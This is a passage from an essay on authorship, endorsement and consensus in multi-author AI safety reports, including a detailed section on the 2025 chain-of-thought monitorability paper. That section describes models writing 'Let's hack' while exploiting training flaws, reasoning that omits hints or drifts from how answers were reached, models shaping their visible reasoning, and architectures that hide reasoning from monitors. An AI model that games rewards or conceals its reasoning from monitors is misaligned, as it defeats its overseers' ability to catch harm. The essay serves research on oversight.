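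Companies and civil society organisations also review the report. For the 2026 edition, outside specialists read early drafts. The panel, the senior advisers and these organisations then commented on a combined draft. The writers and the chair used the comments "where appropriate", according to Bengio and colleagues, so no reviewer could insist on a change.

This table gives the number of people or organisations named in each role.

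| Role | Interim, May 2024 | First full report, January 2025 | Second report, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Writers, including lead writers | 16 | 29 | 33 |
| Scientific coordinator or lead, or advisers to the chair | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Panel nominees | 32 | 33 | 32 |
| Senior advisers | 26 | 32 | 24 |
| **Total** | **76** | **96** | **92** |
| Companies that reviewed a draft | 0 | 14 | 18 |
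| Civil society reviewers | A few | 19 | 30 |

The interim edition gave a total of 75 experts, probably not counting Bengio. Bengio and colleagues wrote that more than 100 experts guided the 2026 edition, a figure that probably includes some of the reviewers.

In every edition, the writers were a minority of the people named. Even so, the arXiv page for the second report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), lists 92 authors, the same number as in the table. They include panel members, who, according to the report, "provided technical feedback only". That would not be enough for authorship under the ICMJE rules.

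A press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), described the report as "authored by" more than 100 independent experts. In the report, however, Bengio and colleagues describe a writing team of just over 30, guided by more than 100 experts. A journalist who read only the press release would think about three times as many people had written the report.

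### What companies contributed

For the interim edition, Bengio took no input from private sector representatives, to avoid conflicts of interest. The writers also put an asterisk beside every reference that an AI company had published and every preprint with at least half its authors at AI companies, so readers could check how much of the evidence for a claim came from the industry. The practice would be useful in any paper about companies, including papers with company authors.

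The panel still included Hiroaki Kitano, a senior executive at Sony nominated by Japan, and the nominees of Mexico and the Philippines, who also worked at companies. None of them came from a frontier lab.

After the interim edition, Bengio began inviting AI companies to submit evidence. He explained that companies had driven most of the recent progress in AI and that their researchers had done some of the risk research the report cited. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the reviewers of the first full report, and OpenAI joined them for the second.

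Company staff are thus reviewers rather than authors, roughly the reverse of the 2020 report on verifiable claims, where OpenAI employees helped lead the writing. The writers can hear about factual mistakes without giving a company's lawyers any power over the text. But the acknowledgements name only the companies, so readers can't tell who commented, what they wanted changed or whether the writers agreed.

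### What the disclaimers leave

The first two editions have the same disclaimer that the report "does not represent the views of the Chair", of any particular writer or adviser, or of the governments that supported it. Read literally, this means that the report represents nobody's views, including those of the Chair, who had the final say over every word. The 2020 disclaimer by Brundage and colleagues made an exception for the corresponding authors.

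Bengio and colleagues softened the disclaimer in 2026 by adding "necessarily", which leaves open whether the report represents the views of the people involved. They also stated that neither the report nor the panel endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach.

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose members serve in a personal capacity, has stated its members' agreement more clearly. According to its *Preliminary Report* (2026), the text represents "a broad consensus among its members", though none of them is expected to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings (presumably meaning "unanimous"). A reader can infer that a typical member accepts most of the report. The *International AI Safety Report* doesn't support that inference about its contributors, although they may agree just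 as widely.

In the first full International AI Safety Report, the experts wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", about what AI can do, its risks and how to reduce them. They hoped the report would help the world move towards greater consensus.

### Two sides in one text

The 2024 rules require the writers to state clearly where experts agree and to explain where and why they disagree. In the interim edition's passage on fairness, for example, the writers cited studies that challenge the view that making an AI system fairer always makes it noticeably less accurate, and found that the conflict can often be resolved in practice. They also reported that some researchers think competing definitions of fairness can be reconciled. They noted that people still debate how to define and measure fairness, and that no existing method removes every risk of bias.

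Readers of this passage learn what the dispute is about and which evidence bears on it, but not which contributors take which side, because the writers attribute the opinions to "some researchers" in the published literature. The evidence probably matters more to a minister choosing a policy, but the passage doesn't help anyone trying to work out what a list of names means.

The same edition was blunter about the worst dangers, stating that mass unemployment, terrorism aided by AI and a loss of human control over AI were all possible, but that experts had "no consensus" about how likely they were or when they might happen. The stated aim of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) was to give a snapshot of scientific understanding and consensus, "or lack thereof". "Consensus" here refers to the state of the field as the writers judged it,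 not to a vote among the 75 contributors.

A drawback of this approach is that the easiest way to satisfy everyone is to list all the possibilities. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that progress in AI up to 2030 could plausibly slow down or stop, continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically. Hardly anyone could object to that sentence, because it rules out almost nothing. They added, more usefully, that current trends are consistent with continued improvement, and they used forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to make the scenarios more specific.

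Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, who wrote for both full reports, thought the disagreements were worth printing. "Even laying out where experts disagree is quite helpful", he said in Ali's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (2025), because those areas often need more research. He also thought the report showed a global consensus among people with "wildly different opinions". His own part in it supports his point about differing opinions. He had criticised what he saw as a shift in AI safety from evidence towards speculation about existential risks, yet he led the section on open models, which anyone can download. He argued there that the writers should judge such models by the risk they add to what people can already do with existing technology.

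Bengio also kept his own judgement separate from the group's by putting it in a "Chair's note" at the front of the first full report. The writers finished the report on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI then announced test results for a new model, o3, that were much better than those of earlier models. In the note, Bengio discussed these results and wrote that the pace of progress might stay high or even increase. He added that experts including himself had until recently thought one of the results was out of reach. If he had put this in the main text, readers could have attributed it to all 96 experts.

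### Ireland's objections

The secretariat sends panel members a near-final version, and anyone who still has a different view can have it noted in a footnote or an appendix to the published report. The interim edition has a page headed "Differing views" with two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee.

Seoighe's first objection was that the report's general tone was "excessively negative". The report did say that the future of AI is not fixed, but he feared that its language could make the outlook seem bleak whatever people did, and that policymakers would then pay less attention. His second objection was to what the report left out. He wanted future editions to assess the effects of AI on education, the information people receive and democratic processes, and he called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission.

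The other 31 nominees recorded no objection. Their silence is weak evidence of agreement, but it is stronger than the 54 authors' silence in 2020 because the secretariat had shown the nominees the text and asked. Some nominees may have got the changes they wanted earlier, and some may have had little time to read, since the whole edition took about six months. A government official may also prefer to object privately. Under the rules, only panel members can record an objection, so writers and senior advisers with doubts had to rely on the disclaimer.

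The contents pages of the two full reports list no section for differing views. There may have been no such views, or the objectors may have accepted footnotes instead. The option to include such a section seems to have remained, because the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page still described it after an update in July 2025.

### The United States in 2026

A government can also withdraw. In July 2025, the panel list on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page included Abby Warren, a lawyer at the US Department of Commerce. That November, an update to the report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) still described a panel with representatives from 30 countries. By February 2026 the panel had 29 countries, and the United States was the only one missing from those in the first full report.

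Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. Its reason is unknown. It may have objected to something in the text or been avoiding international agreements, since it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment.

The list of countries in the report doesn't explain the change. A reader who doesn't compare editions could miss it, just as readers of *Stochastic Parrots* could not see which Google employees had removed their names. The American comments may also have affected the text, though only the writers would know. Several American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, are listed as reviewers.

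Bengio's description of the United States as declining to "sign" conflicts with the panel's formal role, since members are supposed to give technical feedback and not endorse any policy. But it matches how others treat the panel. His office wrote in the press release that the panel "backed" the report, and the UK government expects members to "share and promote" its findings in their own countries. A government that disliked the findings would have good reason not to be listed as a member, despite the disclaimer.

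### Why no government could block a sentence

When the UK government announced the rules in 2024, it said they drew on best practice at bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). But the IPCC approves its texts very differently. Government delegates go through each report's summary for policymakers line by line, with scientists in the room, and approve it by consensus. They accept the much longer underlying report without discussing every line.

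An IPCC summary therefore contains only sentences that no government was determined enough to block. Governments find these sentences hard to disown afterwards, but a few governments can delay or weaken a sentence that the scientists think is right. Governments have no such power over the *International AI Safety Report*, so their presence on its panel commits them to very little, and the United States could leave without stopping the report.

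The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a middle course for the UN panel, in which an advisory council could amend a report's wording if two-thirds of its members agreed to each change. The council would aim to approve the final text by consensus but could do so by the same majority, and the proposal allows notes of dissent. The initiative acknowledged that this might differ from the IPCC's approach, but argued that AI raises broader issues than a traditional scientific panel would deal with and that the UN General Assembly already decides its most important questions by a two-thirds majority.

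Readers would learn much more from votes like these than from a list of nominees. They could distinguish a finding that passed by 31 votes to 1 from a finding that passed by 22 to 10. But a vote can turn a question about evidence into a negotiation, and a result is not false because ten governments dislike it. Publishing the dissents with their reasons would help readers judge whether an objector had found a mistake or disliked the consequences.

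### Other criticism of the process

In August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) published a paper on how countries could assess AI risks together. Its contributors said the UK-led report had achieved a great deal in a short time, but criticised its design. Like the report they were discussing, their paper includes a note that authorship "does not imply agreement with every point".

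Bengio had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI before he got to choose the writers and settle every disputed sentence, so a sceptic could reasonably doubt that he would present the other side fairly. In his favour, he appointed well-known critics of such fears, including Kapoor and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan, who has been a senior adviser on all three editions. Bengio also published Seoighe's complaint about the tone. The critics who stayed on presumably found the process tolerable, though they may also have stayed to improve a text that they partly disliked.

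Whether the report is broad enough is harder to settle. In his note on the interim edition, Bengio admitted that the short schedule had left important issues unaddressed, and promised more on the environment and unequal access to AI. The 2025 report has sections on both, but in 2026 Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks from the most advanced AI and left out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. They explained that they had consulted extensively and that other efforts, such as the UN panel, could cover broader concerns. This is a sensible division of labour, but it would not satisfy someone who shared Seoighe's worry about omissions.

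### How the Singapore Consensus was written

The conference took place on 26 April 2025, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Its planning committee had eight members, including Bengio, Berkeley's Dawn Song and Stuart Russell, Tsinghua's Lan Xue and MIT's Max Tegmark. According to Song and colleagues, the committee prepared a consultation draft and sent it to all participants. The draft then went through several rounds of changes based on written and in-person comments.

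The committee took proposals from the *International AI Safety Report* and more than a dozen other lists of research priorities, including ones by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sören Mindermann, the scientific lead of the 2025 report, and Stephen Casper, another of its writers, were two of the five writing coordinators in Singapore. Two more coordinators worked for the Infocomm Media Development Authority, an agency of Singapore's government.

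The document names 113 people. Eleven of them appear under companies that develop advanced AI:

| Company | People named in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 4 |
| OpenAI | 2 |
| Microsoft | 2 |
| Anthropic | 1 |
| Meta | 1 |
| xAI | 1 |

The person listed under xAI is Dan Hendrycks, but the next edition lists him under the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. So the number of company names depends partly on which of their jobs people choose to mention.

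A name on the list means that the person took part in the conference and contributed in some way. The list doesn't distinguish people who rewrote a section from those who made one comment. The document's affiliation disclaimer was probably essential, because the list includes officials from several governments and employees of competing companies. The disclaimer also let researchers from American and Chinese institutions appear together without either government having to approve the text.

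Song and colleagues wrote that the document "has been designed to synthesise points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". This was their aim, and they may well have achieved it. But in describing the process they mention no vote, no final approval by the participants and no place to record a dissent, so a reader would not know if someone had objected to a topic and lost.

### The 2026 edition

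A second conference followed on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) again listed more than 100 contributors, but this time a steering committee of 14 oversaw the text. Industry held one of the 14 seats, through Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by frontier labs. He had been an ordinary contributor the year before, so industry moved a little closer to the drafting.

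The number of people from the six companies in the table fell from eleven to six: two from Anthropic and one each from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. More Chinese companies took part, and the list now included employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. The contributor list doesn't repeat the 2025 affiliation disclaimer.

The claim of agreement was now firmer. Bengio and colleagues called the document "a scientific consensus on technical AI safety research priorities, not a policy document" and were encouraged by "a high level of expert agreement". They described much the same process as before, in which participants commented on drafts, so the firmer language doesn't seem to rest on a better test of what participants thought.

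Both editions also overstated the support for the *International AI Safety Report*. Song and colleagues described it as "backed by 33 governments", but the panel had nominees from 30 governments and three international organisations. The 2026 edition corrected the number to 29 but kept the word "backed", although the report's disclaimer separates its views from those of the governments.

### What agreement on research costs a company

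The participants in Singapore agreed on which questions deserve research. This is useful to research funders, though it would be surprising if they had agreed on much less. The 2025 document excludes AI policy research, which they would probably have argued about most. Song and colleagues even avoided a dispute over definitions by not claiming that theirs were better than anyone else's.

The organisers argued that although companies compete, some safety research is an "area of mutual interest", and compared this to Boeing and Airbus sharing information on aviation safety. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what people learn often serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost". They are probably right, and this is a good reason to hold the conference. But if companies give up so little by agreeing, a regulator can learn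 almost nothing from a lab employee's name on the list about which rules the employee or the lab would accept.

One topic in the 2026 edition is secure ways to alert outside authorities when a company uses a powerful model internally and crosses a regulatory threshold. A lab employee could sincerely support research on this and still oppose any law requiring such alerts. A company could not, however, support the spending target in "Managing extreme AI risks" without changing its plans.

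The *International AI Safety Report* makes no requests of companies, but its findings can still be awkward for them. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that most efforts to manage the risks remain voluntary, and that dangerous abilities could go unnoticed because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A government could use either finding to justify regulation, so companies have more reason to care about the wording of this report than about that of a list of research topics. Company reviewers could only comment on the report, which is reassuring.

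The 2026 edition of the *Singapore Consensus* has a companion report that goes beyond research priorities and sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, systems that act with little human supervision. For example, developers should limit what an agent can access and make sure people can interrupt it. Following these principles would cost companies money. However, the writers based them partly on what leading developers said about their own practices, so those developers may already follow many of them.

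Bengio and colleagues also accepted that research is not enough. They wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt the best practices, but they left others to design those incentives.

Even on research, the participants did not have to choose between topics. The priorities in the 2026 edition cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, child safety, mental health, AI agents, open models and loss of control, with several lines of work under each, so people with very different worries can all support the list. At the next conference, the organisers could learn more about what matters most to each participant by asking them to divide a fixed budget among the topics. They could then publish the answers.

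## The 2025 paper on monitoring AI reasoning: 41 authors and four endorsers

In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) advised frontier labs on how to build and release their models, whereas the researchers who met in Singapore that April had agreed on topics to study. More than half of the paper's 41 authors worked at those labs, so they were largely advising their own employers. The first page also lists four "expert endorsers", including Geoffrey Hinton. The authors revised the paper in December 2025. Enough time has passed to compare their advice with what the labs did.

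### Readable reasoning, and why it may not last

Reasoning models write out their working, called the chain of thought, in ordinary language before they answer. A person or a second AI system can read it for signs that the model is about to do something harmful. For example, some models have written phrases like "Let's hack" while exploiting flaws in their training.

Korbak and colleagues give a technical reason why monitoring a model's written reasoning works. Nearly all frontier systems are Transformers, which pass each piece of text through a fixed number of layers. A long series of steps won't fit into one pass, so on a hard problem the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Models first learn from human writing, so people can usually follow these notes. On easier problems a model may write out its reasoning without needing to, so innocent-looking text is weaker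 evidence that nothing is wrong.

The paper uses "monitorability" to mean, roughly, how well a monitor can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. Several changes could end this kind of monitoring. If companies train models mainly by rewarding correct answers, the text could drift away from readable English. If they reward the reasoning itself for looking good, it could become a worse guide to how the model decides. New designs could also let models do more of their reasoning internally, without writing it out. The paper acknowledges that monitoring already misses some misbehaviour, and recommends it only alongside other safety methods.

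### Who is on the list

Tomek Korbak, then at the UK AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni, then at Apollo Research, are equal first authors. Thirty-six names follow in alphabetical order. The last three are Bowen Baker of OpenAI, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind and Vlad Mikulik of Anthropic, who are equal senior authors from competing labs.

The paper has no contribution statement. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak said that he wrote the paper with Balesni and that Baker, Mikulik and Shah advised them. The order of names fits that account, but the roles of the other 36 authors are unknown. Yoshua Bengio is listed fourth only because his surname comes early in the alphabet. The 2020 report, which listed names roughly by contribution, put him 58th.

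This table counts each author once, under the first institution beside their name.

| Type of employer | Authors | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | 23 | Google DeepMind 11, OpenAI 6, Anthropic 5, Meta 1 |
| Other AI companies | 3 | Amazon, Magic and Scale AI, with 1 each |
| Government | 6 | UK AI Security Institute 6 |
| Independent research organisations | 8 | Apollo Research 2, Redwood Research 2, four others with 1 each |
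| Universities | 1 | University of Montreal 1 |

Owain Evans lists Berkeley as his second affiliation, so two of the 41 authors have some link to a university. The paper is "cross-sector" because competing companies, a government body and small research groups all took part. It is nearly the opposite of "Managing extreme AI risks", which academics wrote with almost no company employees.

This imbalance does little harm to the technical claims, since few academics can see how companies train their best models. It matters more for the recommendations. Twenty-three people at frontier labs are advising frontier labs, so a reader can assume that the advice is practical. People with less at stake are better placed to judge whether it is enough, but few of them are on the list.

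Many of the authors had also worked on the subject together. According to the reference list, five of the six from OpenAI had co-written a March 2025 study on the risks of training models on how their reasoning looks. Nine of the eleven from Google DeepMind had co-written that company's plan for technical AI safety a month later, as had Mikulik, whom the 2025 paper lists under Anthropic. These people knew the evidence well, but the eleven Google DeepMind names do not represent eleven independent assessments of it.

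It isn't clear how the organisers chose people. One commenter on an AI safety forum noticed that the list included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, and believed that the organisers hadn't invited anyone from there. This is hearsay, but if it is true, the institute's absence is not evidence of its opinion of the paper.

The paper lists Dan Hendrycks under the Center for AI Safety, whereas the *Singapore Consensus* listed him under xAI that spring. Nolan (2025), in *Researchers from top AI labs including Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic warn…*, still described him as a safety adviser to xAI.

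### What separates an author from an endorser

The four endorsers are Samuel Bowman of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. The last two companies have no authors on the paper. Listing endorsers separately is a good idea because it shows readers that Hinton, for example, supports the paper without crediting him for writing it. The organisers could easily have made him the 42nd author, and readers would have assumed that he did some of the work.

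The label would be more useful with a sentence explaining it. Korbak and colleagues don't say whether the four endorse every recommendation or only the general idea, or why these four are not authors. They also don't say what the 36 people in the alphabetical block did to qualify as authors. That block includes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Either may have rewritten a section, or read a draft and approved of it, as Hinton presumably did.

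According to a note on the first page, the paper "represents the views of the individual authors" and not necessarily those of their institutions. The disclaimer about institutions is ordinary, but the statement about authors is unusual, because in the 2020 report and several later papers the organisers warned that authors need not agree with the text. Here, all 41 authors are on record as holding the paper's views. They are therefore endorsers too, and they differ from the four listed endorsers only in having made an unspecified contribution.

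The forum discussion gives some idea of how closely the text matches individual authors' views. A sceptical commenter quoted a sentence in which Korbak and colleagues argue that training makes any reasoning older models write less trustworthy. Someone who called the text "our paper" couldn't find the sentence by searching, asked where it came from, and was inclined to disagree with it. Another commenter pointed out that it ends the paper's first paragraph. A hyphen at a line break had apparently caused the search to miss it.

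After seeing the sentence in context, the first person endorsed the argument but wished the wording were slightly different. They added that "at this level of nuance" the authors would surely disagree about some of the exact claims. Such disagreement seems normal among 41 people, and the sentence is minor. So the note on the first page is probably true of the main argument, but not necessarily of every line.

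### How firm the advice is

Korbak and colleagues make three recommendations to developers:

1. Develop standardised tests of monitorability.
2. Publish the results in system cards, the reports that companies release alongside new models, once credible tests exist.
3. Use the results when deciding whether to train or release a model.

The first two recommendations are fairly firm, though a company can stop publishing if the tests "demonstrably lack safety value" for its purposes. The third is much softer. Developers "should consider" monitorability alongside other test results, and the examples all use the word "might". A developer might consider whether to go ahead with a design whose reasoning nobody can monitor, and explain the decision in the system card if it releases the model. It might go back to an earlier version if monitorability falls during training. It might also decide that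 a small loss of monitorability is acceptable if the model behaves much better.

The recommendations set no minimum for how easy a model must be to monitor. A company could follow them and still release a model that is very hard to monitor, as long as it first tested the model, published the results and considered them. "Managing extreme AI risks", by contrast, named a share of research spending, so a company's failure to reach it would be visible.

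The authors also "don't make an explicit recommendation either way" on whether companies should show the reasoning to users. Users could spot and report problems, but companies might then train the reasoning to look safe to avoid embarrassment or legal trouble, which could make it less honest.

A suspicious reader will see the paper as a compromise among employers. Companies have commercial reasons to hide raw reasoning, because competitors can train their own models on it. A firm rule about new designs could also have been expensive for them. Every lab employee on the list may also have needed approval to publish, and a reviewer would have little objection to a request to "consider" something.

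The authors explained that they weren't sure. They thought it plausible, "though far from clear", that training a model's reasoning directly could make it behave much better, in which case firmly promising never to do so would be a mistake. Some of the forum comments support this caution. One participant recalled that a couple of years earlier, safety researchers had mostly preferred rewarding models for good reasoning steps over rewarding only the right answer, while the 2025 paper treats rewards for reasoning steps as a possible danger. Others remembered much less agreement, and one thought that only five or ten people at Google DeepMind had held the older view for safety reasons. It is sensible to be cautious about permanent rules if expert opinion can change so quickly, or if people can't agree on what it was.

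The same participant defended the soft wording by arguing that companies ignore fixed limits once doing so becomes useful enough, and that a request to weigh the loss of monitorability might therefore last longer.

The authors' explanation about showing reasoning to users is convincing because it is specific and follows from a problem that OpenAI researchers had already studied. Their reason for settling for "consider" is less clear. Uncertainty about one training method doesn't explain why they set no minimum for anything else.

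### How others read the names

VentureBeat reported that scientists at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta had "abandoned their fierce corporate rivalry", and found the companies' "unified stance" notable. It also called Anthropic one of the companies backing the collaboration. The affiliation disclaimer was meant to prevent this reading. Baker was more careful, writing that researchers at many institutions "came to consensus around this important direction", which doesn't attribute a policy to their companies.

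The UK AI Security Institute and Scale AI both list the paper by Korbak and colleagues among their own publications. This is reasonable for the Institute, which had six of the 41 authors, but Scale AI had only one.

Some press coverage called the authors "signatories" and mixed authors and endorsers in one list. On the forum, too, a commenter was pleased to see the major actors in AI safety "sign a common publication" and hoped for "something like an IPCC for AI". Treating authors as signatories is a bad mistake for most papers with long author lists. It does less damage here because the authors state that the paper represents their views, but it still hides the fact that two people wrote most of it.

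VentureBeat also contrasted the paper with "competing research" by Anthropic. In that study, researchers gave models hints about the right answer and checked whether the models' reasoning mentioned them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. This is a serious limitation of monitoring, but the study did not come from a rival group. Four of the paper's authors (Joe Benton, Mikulik, Ethan Perez and Fabien Roger) and two of its endorsers (Bowman and Schulman) had helped write it, and Korbak and colleagues cite it. Someone who read only the headlines could have thought that experts were split, although some of the same people were making both points.

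Another forum commenter was glad about the paper because it made the danger common knowledge, meaning that every lab now knew the others knew about it. But the commenter added that the paper "doesn't commit anyone to anything".

### What the labs have published since

Readers can fairly judge authors who help run a company, such as Chen and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, by what the company does later. That would be unfair to a junior researcher, who may have argued for the paper's advice inside the company and lost.

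The labs have acted on the first recommendation. In December 2025, OpenAI introduced a set of tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* and used them to study how monitorability changes with different kinds of training. The following April, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the data sets and some of the code for others to use. Pachocki and Baker were among the authors.

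Within seven months, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body the labs had set up, went further than the disclaimer on the 2025 paper and publicly took much the same position as the 41 individuals. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites Korbak and colleagues and recommends developing standards to measure monitorability and making it "a key metric in development and deployment decisions", which is slightly firmer than the 2025 paper's "consider". The brief is better evidence of the companies' views than the author list.

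The best evidence on the second recommendation comes from an audit. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed up to mid-October 2026 against five indicators:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and the relevant details of a model's design
- whether people can read the reasoning
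- whether the reasoning reflects how the model actually reached its answer
- how much harmful behaviour the monitoring system catches
- how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone

All three companies got full marks for the last indicator and partial marks for the other four. OpenAI was the first to report on the last indicator in an ordinary model release, for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting on all five is feasible, because at least one company has reported on each. That is a little generous, since no company has fully reported on four of them.

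The companies also define and measure these things differently, mostly using their own private tests, so readers can't compare results between companies. Outsiders have had some access. In a pilot study by METR, companies shared the raw reasoning of internal models under agreed terms. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would "generally seek" to give outside evaluators highly relevant details of a model's design, but warned of the risk of leaks. The audit did not cover Meta, Amazon or the other companies with authors on the 2025 paper.

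The three labs published mostly discouraging results in late 2026. This table draws on the system cards and safety reports that Davies and Bearman quote. The last column covers how well a model can deliberately shape what its reasoning shows. If a model used this ability, its reasoning text would be less reliable.

| Company and model | Monitorability | Model's control over its written reasoning |
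|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | "A substantial decrease" from earlier models | Substantially higher than in GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Concerns similar to OpenAI's about its most powerful models | Slightly higher than in Claude Mythos Preview |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 4 Argon | "More challenging" than before, though the reasoning is still legible | No higher than in Gemini 3.1 Pro, allowing for length |

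Companies gain little from publishing results like these, so the disclosures suggest that someone inside took the advice seriously. The headlines that followed included The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI also disclosed that it had accidentally graded models' reasoning during training, one of the practices that Korbak and colleagues had warned could damage monitorability. It let outsiders examine its analysis, and the reviewer mostly agreed with it in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

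This openness may have other causes. OpenAI was using chain-of-thought monitoring before the paper and might have published its tests anyway. Europe also now requires some reporting. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) explains that companies which have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it reaches the market, covering the company's evaluations and including samples of inputs and outputs. A company may disclose something because a regulator expects it to, without believing in disclosure.

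Publishing test results would also place little burden on a company. Davies and Bearman argue for it partly because it "would not constrain what developers do, only what they report". The third recommendation, about decisions, could be a far greater burden.

### GPT-6 Astra and the third recommendation

In early September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the news site The Information reported that the company had built it partly as a looped Transformer. In this design, text passes several times through the same block of layers before the model writes anything, so more of the reasoning can happen where people can't read it. The design is attractive because it can reduce computing costs. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, mentions studies in which such models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. According to Davies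 and Bearman, OpenAI had not categorically confirmed the design as of November.

Several of the 2025 paper's authors then disagreed in public. Pachocki wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, meaning that Astra could not do vastly more thinking between one written word and the next. He did think that monitorability was getting worse, but for reasons unrelated to the design. Korbak and Balesni, who had moved to OpenAI by then, soon made similar statements, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an essay that collects the reactions.

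Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found it "extremely concerning" that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head". He pointed out that Pachocki's figure was compatible with a design whose depth OpenAI could easily increase later. His colleague Buck Shlegeris worried about a race towards such models. Geoffrey Irving doubted that limiting the depth helps much unless the limit is very low. Daniel Kokotajlo told Pachocki that even if OpenAI went no further, other companies might.

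The three authors who offered reassurance all worked at OpenAI, and the 2025 paper lists no company affiliation for the four who were worried. Loyalty could explain the split, but OpenAI's staff also knew how the company had built Astra, while the other four were relying on a news report and their own tests. All seven could have quoted the 2025 paper in support, because Korbak and colleagues name new designs as a threat but leave it to developers to consider whether to use them.

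Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who did not co-author the 2025 paper, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the AI industry. The paper contains no such redline. OpenAI did most of what the paper recommended: it tested Astra, published an unflattering result and released the model. According to OpenAI, the worst findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to avoid detection, and Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI may have weighed these relevant points carefully, but outsiders can't see whether monitorability ever came close to stopping the release.

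Davies and Bearman conclude that bad publicity may not be enough to preserve monitorability, since OpenAI went ahead despite it. A more favourable interpretation is that OpenAI held back, since The Information reported that it had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. If so, the company gave up some efficiency for monitorability, which would be the biggest sacrifice so far to suggest that Pachocki and Chen meant what they put their names to. But the evidence for this is a news report and the company's own statements.

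A week later, Redwood Research called for a way to check such claims in its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026). Companies would regularly report how much computation their models can do without writing anything down, and outsiders would verify the figures. The reports would also cover unreleased models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Companies would also publish their policy on trading performance against monitorability.

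This goes far beyond what Greenblatt and Shlegeris put their names to in 2025 alongside 23 lab employees, which fits the idea that the earlier wording was a compromise. But Shah and Anca Dragan, whom the 2025 paper lists under Google DeepMind, have also become more demanding. According to Davies and Bearman, Shah and Dragan now want companies to commit to designs with transparent reasoning, or regulators to consider requiring such designs. They also want any company that moves away from written reasoning to show that its models remain just as easy to monitor. If they still work at Google DeepMind, then people employed by a lab can ask for firm rules, and much of the difference between 2025 and 2026 may be that the danger had become easier to see.

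## The 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion: company leaders as coauthors

In September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) asked policymakers to prepare for AI systems that do most of the research and development (R&D) behind better AI systems, and advised governments on what to require of AI companies. The 2025 paper on monitoring had more authors, most of whom were advising their own employers. Only a few of the 2026 paper's 22 authors were company employees, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were also coauthors.

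### The argument and its weak points

Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of progress into months or less. They focus on software. A company can run many copies of an AI system that is good at research and put them to work on its successor almost immediately, whereas better chips take years to make. The successor is even better at research, so the next one arrives sooner.

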